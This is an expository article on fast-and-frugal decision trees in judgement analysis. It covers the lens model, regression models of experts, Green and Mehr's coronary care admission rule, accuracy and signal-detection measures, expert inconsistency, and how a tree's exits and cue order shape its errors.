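# Fast-and-frugal trees as models of expert judgement: how they are built, fitted and tested

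## Judgement analysis and the idea of a fast-and-frugal tree

A fast-and-frugal tree is a decision rule made up of a few yes-or-no questions in a fixed order. At least one answer to each question leads directly to a decision, so a person who follows the rule often stops after one or two questions and ignores the remaining information. Psychologists use these trees both to give people a quick way to sort cases and to describe how experienced people already sort them. The descriptive use belongs to judgement analysis, often called policy capturing, in which researchers study many of a person's judgements to infer how that person uses information.

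In a typical study, an expert gives a verdict on each of several dozen cases, often a plain yes or no. Every case comes with the same set of cues, which are pieces of information that may bear on the judgement. For a doctor, these might be the patient's age, blood pressure and past illnesses. The analyst knows the cue values and the verdicts, but not how the expert reached the verdicts, and looks for a rule that derives them from the cue values. *Information acquisition and cognitive processes during strategic decision-making* (Pizzo, Fosgaard and colleagues, 2022) reports a recent study of this type. Participants rated 30 descriptions of possible collaborations between industry and university scientists, each with 16 attributes, and then ranked the attributes by importance.

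The cases may be real or invented. With invented "paper" cases, a researcher can give many experts the same cases and include repeats to see how consistent each expert is. Clare Harries, in the Brunswik Society's *Clinical Judgement Analysis*, describes work by the rheumatologist John Kirwan in which specialists judged real patients and paper versions of the same patients very similarly. Kirwan warned, however, that researchers must check whether this holds for every new set of cases.

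### The lens model

The framework for this work came out of research on perception. Around 1930 Fritz Heider and Egon Brunswik were both interested in how people perceive objects to which they have no direct access. Heider supplied the comparison with a lens, and Brunswik turned it into a model with quantities that one could measure. (Brunswik usually gets the whole credit, which Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues (2025), in *Brunswik's Lens Model*, consider misleading.)

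The lens model places a row of cues between the true state of the world on the left, such as tomorrow's temperature or a patient's illness, and a person's judgement of it on the right. Lines connect the cues to both sides. The strength of the line between a cue and the true state is the cue's ecological validity, or how closely the cue goes with the truth. The strength of the line between a cue and the judgement is cue utilisation, or how closely the judgement follows the cue. An arc joining the two ends represents achievement, usually the correlation between judgement and truth.

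Kenneth Hammond, a student of Brunswik's, applied the model to clinical judgement in 1955. In one of his examples, ten clinicians estimated the intelligence of 78 patients from their responses to the Rorschach inkblot test, and a standard IQ test supplied the true scores. *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making* (Dhami and Mumpower, 2018) reports that the clinicians' estimates had a median correlation of 0.47 with IQ, and that a regression equation on the four most valid Rorschach cues did hardly better, at 0.479. Hammond then built a separate equation for each clinician from that clinician's judgements of 39 patients, and used it to predict the same clinician's judgements of the other 39. The median correlation between predicted and actual judgements was 0.85, so the equations predicted the clinicians far better than the clinicians or the cues predicted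 IQ. Some clinicians relied on cues of no value, and others neglected good ones.

Hammond's other example covered only the judgement side of the lens model. Clinicians judged from psychological tests how patients would respond to surgical anaesthesia, but there was no objective measure of the response to compare with their judgements. Hammond could only compare the clinicians' models with one another. This one-sided design has since become the most common version of the lens model. Often no right answer exists, or researchers cannot obtain it for ethical or legal reasons, and some researchers only want to know how far experts agree.

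### Regression as the standard model

Hammond's equations were multiple linear regressions. Hogarth and Karelaia (2006), in *On heuristic and linear models of judgment*, call the linear model the "work-horse" of the field. For a judge who sees k cues it has the form

J = b₁X₁ + b₂X₂ + … + bₖXₖ + e

where J is the judgement, the X's are the cue values, the b's are weights and e is whatever the weighted sum fails to reproduce. The analyst chooses the weights that make the squared errors as small as possible. For yes-or-no judgements the usual variant is logistic regression, which converts the weighted sum into a probability of "yes".

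Regression owed its position partly to results like the 0.85 above, which later studies of many kinds of expert bore out, and partly to convenience. An analyst can fit the same sort of equation to both sides of the lens and then relate the two. Hammond and his colleagues published a formula for this in 1964, and Ledyard Tucker simplified it in the same year:

rₐ = G · Rₑ · Rₛ + C · √(1 − Rₑ²) · √(1 − Rₛ²)

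Here rₐ is achievement. Rₑ is the correlation between the truth and the best weighted sum of the cues, and Rₛ is the corresponding correlation for the judgements. G measures how well the two weighted sums agree with each other. C measures any agreement that the sums miss, and is negligible in most tasks. If C is zero, rₐ cannot exceed Rₑ, so when Rₑ is 0.5, even a judge who weights the cues perfectly and consistently cannot achieve more than 0.5.

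Success led Hammond and his colleagues to make the stronger claim, in 1964, that the clinicians' inferences were nearly identical to multiple regression in content as well as in function. According to Dhami and Mumpower, Hammond withdrew this claim three decades later and counted his overemphasis on regression among his own sins, since the lens model does not require it.

In *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, Paul Hoffman (1960) held that a mathematical model describes a judgement process adequately if it predicts the judgements well. He used "paramorphic" for a description that reproduces the judgements but is not meant to copy the judge's mental steps. He also showed how regression weights can mislead. Suppose one cue correlates 0.40 with the judgements, a second cue correlates zero with them, and the two cues correlate 0.707 with each other. The regression then gives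 the second cue a weight of −0.57, even if the judge never saw that cue. Hoffman's remedy was to multiply each weight by the cue's own correlation with the judgements and divide by the squared multiple correlation, which gives the second cue a weight of zero.

His remedy does not change the form of the model. Taken literally as a description of thinking, the equation implies that the expert attends to all the cues, weights each one and adds up the results. Critics found this hard to believe of people who decide in a hurry. Hogarth and Karelaia give two reasons for doubt. People have trouble computing a weighted sum of more than about three cues and resort to something simpler, and they find it hard, emotionally as well as intellectually, to trade one consideration off against another. The regression studies also support this doubt, since their equations contain on average only about three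 cues with statistically significant weights. Pizzo and colleagues tracked their participants' eyes and found that they spent less time on the information as the scenarios went by and looked selectively, in line with what drove their ratings. This is evidence that people leave out some information, but it is much weaker evidence about how they combine the rest.

Not all experts decide in a hurry, either. Katsikopoulos, Pachur and colleagues (2008), in *From Meehl to Fast and Frugal Heuristics (and Back)*, suggest that clinicians may avoid simple rules because they have to justify their decisions, which tends to make people process information more thoroughly. Clinicians also rarely get the feedback they would need to learn which cue should come first.

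### Compensatory and non-compensatory models

The dispute is partly about whether several weaker cues can together outweigh a stronger one. They can in regression, which is a compensatory model, but not in a non-compensatory model, where no later cue overturns a decision that an earlier cue has produced. If three yes-or-no cues are worth 4, 2 and 1 points, the weights are non-compensatory because the first cue outweighs the other two combined. If the cues are worth 4, 3 and 2 points, the weights are compensatory, since the two weaker cues together outweigh the first.

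The two kinds of model can be very hard to tell apart from decisions alone. Ulrich Hoffrage, in the newsletter of the Brunswik Society (1998), compared regression with Take The Best, a non-compensatory rule for choosing between two options. A person using Take The Best looks at the most valid cue first, chooses the option it favours, and goes on to the next cue only if the first does not separate the two. Hoffrage applied both methods to pairs of German cities, and when both made a prediction, they agreed in 96% of comparisons. Someone who always added up the cues and someone who always stopped at the first decisive one would therefore look almost alike in a standard regression analysis. The good fit of regression, on which its reputation rested, was thus weak evidence that experts add up cues.

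### The fast-and-frugal tree

Take The Best is for choosing between two things. Many expert decisions concern one case at a time: admit this patient or not, grant this defendant bail or not. For such tasks Laura Martignon, Oliver Vitouch, Masanori Takezawa and Malcolm Forster introduced the fast-and-frugal tree in 2003. A tree with m cues has m + 1 exits, one at each of the first m − 1 cues and two at the last. An exit is an answer that ends the questions with a decision. Three yes-or-no cues thus give four exits, whereas a full tree that separates every combination of answers needs eight. (Some researchers had already fitted a one-sided relative, the matching heuristic, to decisions in court.)

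The standard illustration is older than the name. More than half of the patients whom American hospitals admit with chest pain turn out not to have acute cardiac ischaemia, a shortage of blood to the heart muscle, as Hagen (1997), in *Making Decisions About Admitting Patients to Coronary Care Units*, noted in an editorial, and coronary care beds are scarce. The article that prompted the editorial, by Green and Mehr (1997), *What alters physicians' decisions to admit to the coronary care unit?*, contained a short rule for deciding who needs one. Later writers drew it as a tree:

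1. Does the electrocardiogram show changes in the ST segment, a particular stretch of the heartbeat's trace? If yes, coronary care unit. If no, go on.
2. Is chest pain the patient's chief complaint? If no, ordinary nursing bed with monitoring. If yes, go on.
3. Is any one other factor present, such as a past heart attack, the use of nitroglycerin for chest pain, or abnormal T waves (another part of the trace)? If yes, coronary care unit. If no, nursing bed.

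A woman who is short of breath and has a raised ST segment, but no other finding on the list, goes to the coronary care unit after one question. A man whose chief complaint is dizziness has a normal ST segment, but he has had a heart attack, takes nitroglycerin and has inverted T waves. He gets a nursing bed after two questions, and the doctor never reaches the three findings that suggest a heart problem. A third patient has a normal ST segment, complains mainly of chest pain and has had a heart attack. This patient goes to the unit after all three questions, but would have gone to a nursing bed without the earlier heart attack.

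Green and Mehr also considered a simple tally, under which a patient goes to the unit if more than two of the listed factors are present. The tally is compensatory, and it reverses the first two decisions. The woman has one factor and gets the nursing bed, while the man has three and goes to the unit. A weighted sum, however, can reproduce the tree's decisions exactly. If a "yes" to the three questions scores 4, 2 and 1 points respectively, and everyone with 3 points or more goes to the unit, every patient is sent to the same place as under the tree. A doctor using the sum adds up all three answers, whereas a doctor using the tree may stop at the first.

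### What Green and Mehr found

The rule came out of a failed trial of a different decision aid. The trial took place in a 100-bed hospital in a rural American town, where residents (doctors in training) chose between the coronary care unit and a monitored nursing bed for patients with suspected heart disease. In 1984–85 they had sent 97 of 108 such patients (90%) to the unit. Green and Mehr hoped to reduce this proportion with the Heart Disease Predictive Instrument, a logistic formula that converts seven findings into a probability of acute ischaemia. For a year from July 1988, they gave residents pocket cards with the probabilities one week and withdrew them the next.

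The cards made no difference to how many patients the residents sent to the unit, which was 57% in weeks with the cards and 53% in weeks without. Both figures were far below the earlier 90%, but the drop had come before the trial, in the months after Green presented the instrument at a departmental conference. The residents now sent fewer patients without infarctions (heart attacks) to the unit, and did not miss a larger share of the infarctions. Interviews afterwards may help explain the change, because the residents could not recall the probabilities on the cards but could still name the factors behind them months later.

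Green and Mehr inferred that the residents had learned which cues to look at and needed no calculation. To show that this was possible, they plotted the short rule, the tally, the instrument and the residents on the same graph, with infarction as the true outcome for all 292 patients in the study. Both simple rules did about as well as the instrument and the residents after the conference. Green and Mehr conceded that they could not rule out other explanations for the change, such as turnover of residents between 1985 and 1988, although private doctors at the same hospital had kept their old habits throughout.

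### Predicting the world and predicting the expert

The original study showed that a doctor who followed the rule would have sorted patients well. It did not compare the rule with the residents' decisions patient by patient, so the idea that any resident followed it, or decided as if following it, remained a conjecture. The tree later became famous as a description of how doctors think, although the study had not tested it as one.

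An analyst must choose a criterion, which is what the model is fitted to predict. Harries and Dhami (2001), in *On the descriptive validity and prescriptive utility of fast and frugal models*, observe that fast-and-frugal models can describe both the environment and judgement, the two sides of the lens. The criterion is the true outcome on the environment side (whether the patient had an infarction) and the expert's decision on the judgement side (whether the doctor sent the patient to the unit). A tree may predict one well and the other badly.

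An accurate diagnostic rule can be a much worse model of doctors' decisions than an inaccurate one, as the hospital's own figures for 1984–85 show. Of the 108 patients, 97 went to the unit and 24 had infarctions. A model that sends everybody to the unit reproduces 90% of the residents' decisions but is right about infarction in 22% of cases. A perfect rule, which would send only the 24 patients with infarctions, could agree with the residents on at most 35 patients, or 32%: the 24, if all of them went to the unit, and the 11 whom the residents kept out.

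The two criteria are harder to separate in studies that use expert opinion because they lack a true outcome. Frank Kee, whose work Harries summarised in the Brunswik Society report, studied how 50 practitioners managed asthma in an emergency department. Kee counted an answer as correct if more than 75% of consultants agreed on it. Logistic regressions fitted to each practitioner's judgements predicted this consensus better than models in the style of Take The Best fitted to the same judgements. Because the comparison measured agreement with senior colleagues, it does not show which type of model better reproduced each practitioner's decisions or which would have served the patients better.

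## Measuring how well a tree reproduces judgements

Whichever criterion the analyst picks, each case can turn out in only four ways. Take a tree that is meant to reproduce a doctor's decisions about who goes to the coronary care unit. Tree and doctor may agree on yes, which is a hit, or on no, which is a correct rejection. In a miss, the doctor's answer was yes and the tree's is no. A false alarm is the reverse. The analyst counts the cases of each kind and enters them in a two-by-two table:

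| | Expert's answer: yes | Expert's answer: no |
|---|---|---|
| **Tree's answer: yes** | hits (H) | false alarms (FA) |
| **Tree's answer: no** | misses (M) | correct rejections (CR) |

The terms "miss" and "false alarm" come from detection tasks and are misleading here. When the criterion is an expert's decision, a miss is a yes by the expert that the tree failed to reproduce, whether or not that decision was correct. If a doctor sends a patient with a heart attack to an ordinary bed and the tree's answer is the coronary care unit, the analyst has to count a false alarm, although the tree's answer was better for the patient.

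### Measures of accuracy

Phillips, Neth and colleagues (2017), in *FFTrees*, introduced a free software package for building fast-and-frugal trees and used five measures, all of which follow from the four counts:

sensitivity = H / (H + M)

specificity = CR / (CR + FA)

overall accuracy = (H + CR) / (H + M + FA + CR)

balanced accuracy = (sensitivity + specificity) / 2

weighted accuracy = w × sensitivity + (1 − w) × specificity

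For a tree fitted to an expert, sensitivity is the share of the expert's yes decisions that the tree reproduces, and specificity is the share of the no decisions that it reproduces. Overall accuracy is the proportion of all cases on which the tree and the expert agree. Balanced accuracy gives the yes and no decisions equal influence, however many there are of each.

The weight w lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much sensitivity matters. Phillips and colleagues give the example of airport bag screening, where a false alarm leads to half an hour of searching by hand and a miss may lead to deaths, so w should be well above 0.5. This reasoning does not apply to a tree that only describes an expert, because a wrong description harms nobody. For such a tree, balanced accuracy, which sets w at 0.5, is a sensible default unless the researcher is mainly interested in one of the two decisions.

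The package's standard example is a tree for heart disease. Its criterion is the diagnosis, not any doctor's decision. It has three questions:

1. Does a thallium scan, which shows how well blood flows into the heart, reveal a defect? If yes, high risk. If no, go on.
2. Does the patient have chest pain of any recorded type? If yes, low risk. If no, go on.
3. Does fluoroscopy, a continuous X-ray, show at least one coloured major vessel? If yes, high risk. If no, low risk.

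Phillips and colleagues tried the tree on 153 patients whom they had kept out of the fitting. Phillips and Neth (2025), in *Creating FFTs with FFTrees()*, give the counts:

| | Disease | No disease | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **High risk** | 64 | 19 | 83 |
| **Low risk** | 9 | 61 | 70 |
| **Total** | 73 | 80 | 153 |

Sensitivity is 64/73, or 0.88, and specificity is 61/80, or 0.76. Overall accuracy is 125/153, or 0.82. Balanced accuracy is also 0.82, because the two groups of patients are nearly the same size. The rows of the table give the predictive values, which measure how far to trust each of the tree's answers. The positive predictive value is 64/83, or 0.77, the share of patients classed as high risk who have the disease. The negative predictive value is 61/70, or 0.87, the share of patients classed as low risk who do not.

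A second tree from the same fitting shows the effect of w. It starts with the same questions but adds a fourth for patients with no coloured vessel, instead of classing them as low risk straight away. It identifies 67 of the 73 patients with the disease, with 26 false alarms. Its balanced accuracy is lower than the first tree's, at 0.80, but with w at 0.8 its weighted accuracy is higher, at 0.87 against 0.85. The second tree has the higher weighted accuracy when w is above about 0.68, so the better tree depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm.

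### Comparing the tree with the commoner answer

Overall accuracy is misleading when one answer is rare. If one case in 100 is positive, a rule that always answers no is right 99 times out of 100 but misses the positive case, so its sensitivity is 0, its specificity is 1 and its balanced accuracy is 0.5. A rule that finds the positive case and raises five false alarms has a lower overall accuracy, 95%, but a balanced accuracy of 0.97. Even that figure needs care, because the rule's sensitivity would fall from 1 to 0 if it missed the single positive case. It therefore helps if a study reports the four counts as well as the percentages.

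The same thing happens with experts who nearly always decide the same way. A tree that matched 90% of the decisions of Green and Mehr's residents in 1984–85 might have captured nothing about how they told patients apart, since sending every patient to the unit would match as many. A study should therefore report the tree's score alongside the score from always giving the more common answer. For the heart-disease patients, always answering "no disease" is right in 80 of 153 cases, or 52%, so the tree's 82% is a real improvement.

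When a study fits a separate model to each expert, each model needs to be compared with a baseline for that expert. Dhami (2001), in *Bailing and jailing the fast and frugal way*, asked 81 English magistrates to decide on bail in invented cases. Dhami measured fit as the percentage of a magistrate's own decisions that a model predicted, and expected any valid model to beat 50%, because the magistrates made roughly as many punitive decisions (custody, or bail with conditions) as non-punitive ones (unconditional bail). On average, they granted unconditional bail in about 12 of the 27 cases used for fitting, but the number ranged from 2 to 23. Always predicting a punitive decision would match 93% of the decisions of a magistrate who granted unconditional bail twice, and always predicting unconditional bail would match 85% for one who granted it 23 times. A model that predicts 80% of either magistrate's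 decisions therefore does worse than a rule that uses no cues.

### d-prime and the area under the curve

Some studies use measures from signal detection theory, which separates the ability to tell two kinds of case apart from the readiness to answer yes. One of them is d-prime:

d′ = z(sensitivity) − z(1 − specificity)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the mean. A d-prime of zero means that the tree answers yes as often for negative cases as for positive ones. The heart-disease tree has a d-prime of about 1.9. The formula gives an infinite value if sensitivity or specificity is exactly 1, so software adjusts the counts slightly, which can change the result a great deal in small samples. Another tree listed by Phillips and Neth produces no false alarms but misses 45 of the 73 patients with the disease. Its d-prime is 2.44, well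 above the main tree's, but its balanced accuracy is only 0.69.

The area under the curve suits models that give each case a score, as logistic regression does. The analyst moves the threshold for a yes from strict to lenient, plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate, and measures the area beneath the curve. This area equals the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Kee used it to compare models in the asthma study that the Brunswik Society report summarises. A single tree gives only one point on the graph. Joining that point to the bottom-left and top-right corners gives an area equal to the tree's balanced accuracy, which can put the tree at a disadvantage against a regression whose area is measured across all thresholds.

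### The limit set by the expert's own inconsistency

Experts do not always decide the same case in the same way, because they get tired or bored and their attention shifts. The Brunswik Society (2025) adds that inconsistency depends on the uncertainty of the environment and the number of cues. A model that uses only the cues cannot predict this inconsistency. Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth (2021) therefore describe judgement analysis as a way to bring out "the consistent policy underlying inconsistent judgments".

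Repeated cases show how large the inconsistent part is. At the 2002 meeting on clinical judgement analysis, Tom Stewart recommended a separate sample of cases for this purpose. A simple percentage of repeated answers has the same weakness as overall accuracy, so researchers often use Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. If an expert answers yes half the time and repeats 80% of the answers, kappa is 0.6. If an expert answers yes 90% of the time, chance alone gives 82% agreement, and repeating 80% of the answers gives a kappa slightly below zero.

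Dhami's magistrates saw seven of their cases twice. Kappa between their first and second decisions averaged 0.69, with perfect agreement for 29 of the 81 magistrates and a kappa below 0.40 for 12. Seven pairs measure consistency only roughly, because a magistrate who repeats 90% of decisions in the long run has a 48% chance of repeating all seven. Boredom may also have lowered agreement, since the second copies came at the end of the booklet, and memory of the first copies may have raised it.

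Instead of repeating cases, analysts have sometimes used the fit of a regression to measure an expert's consistency. Dhami objects that a poor fit may only mean that regression is the wrong kind of model. An expert who followed some other rule perfectly would make the same decision each time a case was repeated, but could still look inconsistent in a regression analysis.

If an expert who sees the same cases twice gives the same answer 80% of the time, the most decisions a tree could match is between 80% and about 89%, depending on how the inconsistency is spread across cases. Suppose the expert gives the usual answer to every case with probability p, independently each time. The two answers then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 0.8 when p is about 0.89, so a model that always gave the usual answer would match about 89% of decisions. This is higher than 80% because the expert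 can slip on either occasion when answering twice, but a comparison with a fixed rule involves only one set of slips. Suppose instead that the expert is certain about 60% of the cases and in effect tosses a coin for the rest. The answers again agree 80% of the time, but in the long run no model can match more than 80% of the decisions.

A tree that matches 80% of this expert's decisions on new cases may therefore have captured everything predictable about them, or it may fall up to nine percentage points short. If the expert had always made the same decision when shown a case again, the same 80% would mean that a fifth of the decisions depended on something missing from the tree.

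There is some evidence that models can agree with people better than people agree with themselves, but it comes from comparing different groups of people. In *Limits on Predictability of Risky Choice Behavior*, Sifar and Srivastava asked 58 people to choose between safe options and gambles, and gave them the same problems again at least a week later. Kappa between the two occasions was only 0.25. A standard model of risky choice had reached 0.43 and 0.51 on data from earlier prediction tournaments, but it reached only 0.23 on the choices of these 58 people. Sifar and Srivastava suspect that tournament models were overfitted, though the tournament participants may simply have been more consistent.

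If inconsistency limits fit, consistent experts should be easier to predict. Dhami tested this and reported a significant correlation between magistrates' consistency and the fit of the matching heuristic on the cases used for fitting. Dhami took this as confirmation, but the printed correlation is −0.23, so the more consistent magistrates were slightly harder to predict. The correlation was 0.05 on the cases kept out of the fitting. These results don't support the idea, though the test is weak because each magistrate had only seven repeated cases.

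### Speed and frugality

Two trees with the same accuracy may need very different amounts of information. Phillips and colleagues measure speed by the mean number of cues used. If a tree decides half the cases on one cue and the other half on two, the mean is 1.5. They measure frugality by the percentage of cues ignored:

percentage of cues ignored = 100 × (1 − mean cues used / number of cues available)

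The heart-disease tree uses 1.73 cues per patient on average in the testing set. The data contain 13 cues, so it ignores 87% of them. (The published figure is 88%. Phillips and Neth (2025), in *Accuracy statistics in FFTrees*, show a calculation that arrives at this figure by dividing by 14, which counts the diagnosis itself as a cue.)

Speed and frugality can differ, although earlier studies usually treated them as the same thing. A tree that uses 10 cues on average is slow by most standards, but if the data contain 100 cues, it ignores 90% of them. If a researcher deletes the 90 unused cues, the same tree is just as slow but ignores none. Likewise, the share of cues that the heart-disease tree ignores would drop from 87% to 42% if the data contained only the tree's own three cues.

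This matters for studies of experts because the researcher decides how many cues go into each case description. Adding ten irrelevant details to every case would make a tree look more frugal even if the expert's decisions didn't change. The mean number of cues used avoids this problem, but it depends on the mix of cases. It will be lower in a sample with many clear-cut cases, because more cases leave the tree at the first question.

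Both measures also treat all cues as equally costly. In the heart-disease data, asking a patient's age costs $1, while the thallium scan, which the tree uses first, costs $102.90. Using the tree costs about $123 per patient, compared with about $300 for collecting every cue. The tree leaves out 87% of the cues but saves only about three-fifths of the money.

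## How cue order and exits set the decision and the balance of errors

Because a fast-and-frugal tree has no weights, an analyst who has picked the cues and decided which value of each points towards yes only has to choose the exits and the order of the cues. The exits largely determine whether the tree errs towards yes or no.

Every cue except the last has one exit, which can be positive or negative. A positive exit gives a yes to cases that have the cue, a negative exit gives a no to cases that lack it, and the remaining cases go on to the next cue. The last cue has both exits, so it offers no choice. A tree with m cues in a fixed order therefore has 2^(m−1) possible exit structures, which means four for three cues, eight for four and 16 for five.

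Martignon, Vitouch, Takezawa and Forster named two of these shapes when they introduced the trees in 2003. In a rake, all exits before the last cue are on the same side. A positive rake gives a yes if any cue is positive, and a negative rake gives one only if every cue is positive. The matching heuristic is a rake. A zig-zag tree alternates between positive and negative exits. Every three-cue tree is either a rake or a zig-zag, but with five cues 12 of the 16 structures are neither.

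One of those 12 is used in emergency medicine. *A Signal-Detection Analysis of Fast-and-Frugal Trees* (Luan, Schooler and Gigerenzer, 2011) describes START, a triage procedure that paramedics used in New York on 11 September 2001. In the paper's simplified version, anyone who can walk waits. Anyone else who is not breathing, breathes too fast, has poor circulation or cannot follow simple commands gets immediate treatment, and the remaining people wait. If "immediate" counts as yes, START has one negative exit, then three positive exits, then a last question with one exit of each kind.

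### An example with 40 referrals

Suppose a family doctor has decided whether to refer 40 patients to a specialist, and has referred 20 of them. The analyst knows three cues for each patient, A, B and C, and writes 1 if a cue is present and 0 if it is absent. All three point towards referral. The numbers are invented:

| A, B, C | Referred | Not referred | 4A + 2B + C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 8 | 0 | 7 |
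| 1, 1, 0 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 3 | 6 | 2 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 |

One tree asks about cues A, B and C in that order, with a positive exit at A and a negative exit at B. The 14 patients with cue A get a yes immediately, and the doctor referred 12 of them. Of the other 26, the 11 without cue B get a no, and the doctor referred one of them. Of the remaining 15, the six with cue C get a yes (the doctor referred four), and the nine without it get a no (the doctor referred three). In total, the tree reproduces 16 of the doctor's 20 referrals and 16 of the 20 refusals.

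The other three exit structures use the same cues in the same order, but their results are very different:

| Exit at A | Exit at B | A yes requires | Hits | False alarms | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| positive | positive | any of A, B, C | 20 | 14 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| positive | negative | A, or both B and C | 16 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| negative | positive | A, and B or C | 12 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
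| negative | negative | all of A, B, C | 8 | 0 | 0.40 | 1.00 |

On a graph of sensitivity against false-alarm rate, the four trees lie on a curve that climbs steeply and then flattens. The negative-negative tree has a sensitivity of 0.40 with no false alarms. The other three reach sensitivities of 0.60 at a false-alarm rate of 0.05, 0.80 at 0.20 and 1.00 at 0.70. Each step along the curve adds four hits, but the first step adds one false alarm, the second adds three and the third adds ten.

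Whether a step raises weighted accuracy depends on w, the weight given to sensitivity. The positive-negative tree scores 0.80 for any w, because its sensitivity and specificity are equal. The positive-positive tree scores 0.3 + 0.7w, which exceeds 0.80 when w is above 5/7, or about 0.71. At that weight, a miss counts 2.5 times as much as a false alarm, and the last step adds 2.5 percentage points to the false-alarm rate for each point it takes off the miss rate. The positive-negative tree scores highest when w is between about 0.43 and 0.71, the negative-positive tree when w is between 0.20 and about 0.43, and the negative-negative tree when w is below 0.20.

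With w at 0.5, the usual choice for describing an expert, the positive-negative tree scores 0.80 and the negative-positive tree 0.775. The positive-negative tree also produces 20 referrals, as many as the doctor made, whereas the other trees produce 34, 13 and 8. The exits of a fitted tree therefore partly reflect how readily the expert says yes. Two doctors who look at the same cues in the same order may need trees with different exits only because one is more cautious.

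### Exits as thresholds on a score

The last column of the table of patients gives each one a score of 4A + 2B + C, with the same weights that reproduced Green and Mehr's tree. All four trees amount to a threshold on this score:

- positive-positive: yes from 1 point
- positive-negative: yes from 3 points
- negative-positive: yes from 5 points
- negative-negative: yes from 7 points

The linear model's score sorts the profiles as a dictionary sorts words, by the first cue, then by the second among profiles with the same first cue, and so on. A tree splits this list at one point, which its exits determine. Changing the exits therefore has the same effect as moving the model's threshold.

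Martignon, Katsikopoulos and Woike (2008) showed in *Categorization with limited resources* that every fast-and-frugal tree makes the same decisions as some weighted sum with non-compensatory weights and a threshold, and that every such sum has a matching tree. Woike, Hoffrage and Martignon (2017) restate this result in *Integrating and Testing Natural Frequencies, Naïve Bayes, and Fast-and-Frugal Trees*. The even thresholds in the example belong to shorter trees. "Yes from 4 points" uses only cue A, and "yes from 2 points" means A or B, with C ignored. That two-cue tree has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.50, and it would beat both the positive-positive and the positive-negative tree for any w between about 0.67 and 0.80, so the switch at 0.71 holds only among trees that use all three cues.

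The result guarantees that some set of non-compensatory weights reproduces a tree, but compensatory weights may do so too. For example, if A is worth 3 points and B and C are worth 2 each, B and C together outweigh A, but a threshold of 3 points still gives exactly the same decisions as the positive-negative tree. An expert whose decisions fit that tree perfectly could therefore be adding up cues with compensatory weights.

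### Rules that no tree can express

Some simple rules, such as "refer if at least two of the three cues are present", cannot be written as a fast-and-frugal tree. Under this rule, a patient with B and C is referred but a patient with only A is not. On the score, however, the patient with only A has 4 points and the patient with B and C has 3, so the first meets any threshold that the second meets. Reordering the cues does not help, because one answer to the tree's first question must be enough to decide the case, and under this rule no single answer is.

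The rules "at least one" and "all three" are both rakes. An expert who counts cues and requires at least one, or all three, therefore makes the same decisions as someone who follows a tree. Only requiring at least two would lead to different decisions.

In the example, the two-out-of-three rule matches 33 of the doctor's 40 decisions, one more than the best tree. The difference comes from the one patient who had only cue A, whom the doctor did not refer. A researcher who wants to know whether weaker cues can outweigh A for this doctor needs many patients with only A and many with only B and C. The example has one patient with only A and six with only B and C, and a sample of real patients may be just as uneven.

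Other rules can't be expressed as either a fast-and-frugal tree or a weighted sum. If a doctor refers patients who have exactly one of two cues, the meaning of each cue depends on whether the other is present, and no set of weights can capture that. The rule requires a full tree with an exit for each combination of cues.

### The first differing exit

In the example it is easy to see which tree gives more yeses. This is harder with longer trees, and counting the positive exits can give the wrong answer. Luan and colleagues proved a rule for comparing two trees that have the same cues in the same order. The more liberal tree is the one with the positive exit at the first cue where their exits differ. It has at least as many hits and at least as many false alarms as the other.

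Both trees treat every case alike up to the cue where they differ, so the same cases reach that cue. The tree with the positive exit gives a yes to all of these cases that have the cue. The tree with the negative exit gives a no to all those that lack it, so it can give a later yes only to cases that have the cue, and the other tree has already given those a yes. This proof holds however the cues are distributed and however good they are.

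Later exits can therefore never make up for an earlier one. Luan and colleagues compare two five-cue trees, one with a positive exit followed by three negative ones and the other with a negative exit followed by three positive ones. The second tree has the same structure as START. It is more conservative than the first, despite having three positive exits against one, because a case must pass the first question to get a positive decision.

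The rule holds in any data, and the heart-disease data show how much the exits can matter. For these patients, the software of Phillips and Neth produced seven trees that start with the same cues in the same order but differ in their exits and in whether they use a fourth cue. In the testing set, the positive rake identified 72 of the 73 patients with the disease but raised false alarms for 56 of the 80 without it. The longest negative rake identified only 22 of the 73 but raised no false alarms. The other five trees were in between, in the order that the rule requires.

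Woike and colleagues found the same pattern when the cue order varied with the shape of the tree, a case where the rule does not guarantee it. They built rakes and zig-zags for 11 sets of medical data. In every set, the negative rake had the fewest false alarms and the lowest sensitivity. The zig-zag starting with a negative exit came next, followed by the zig-zag starting with a positive exit and then the positive rake.

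### When one error costs more

Signal detection theory has an exact prescription for unequal errors. A person should say yes when the evidence is more than β times as likely in a positive case as in a negative one, where

β = (value of a correct rejection − value of a false alarm) / (value of a hit − value of a miss) × (negative cases / positive cases)

Luan and colleagues tried three sets of payoffs with equal numbers of positive and negative cases. Correct answers always earned 10 points. In the balanced condition, every error lost 10 points. Of the other two conditions, one raised the penalty for misses to 50 points and the other raised the penalty for false alarms to 50. The formula gives a β of 1 for the balanced payoffs, one third when misses have the larger penalty and 3 when false alarms do.

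The 40 referrals can illustrate the effect if the 20 referred patients are taken to be the ones who truly needed a specialist. The average number of points per patient is then:

| Exits at A and B | Miss costs 50 | Balanced | False alarm costs 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive-positive | 3.0 | 3.0 | −11.0 |
| positive-negative | 2.0 | 6.0 | 2.0 |
| negative-positive | −2.5 | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| negative-negative | −8.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

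Luan and colleagues found a similar pattern in thousands of simulated tasks. The positive rake earned the most when misses were heavily penalised, with the positive-negative tree close behind, but it earned far less than all the others when false alarms were heavily penalised. The two zig-zags did best under balanced payoffs. A person only has to know roughly which error is worse to choose well among four trees, while the formula requires exact values and the proportion of positive cases. However, trees give coarser control, because their balance of errors moves in jumps, whereas a threshold on evidence can move by any amount.

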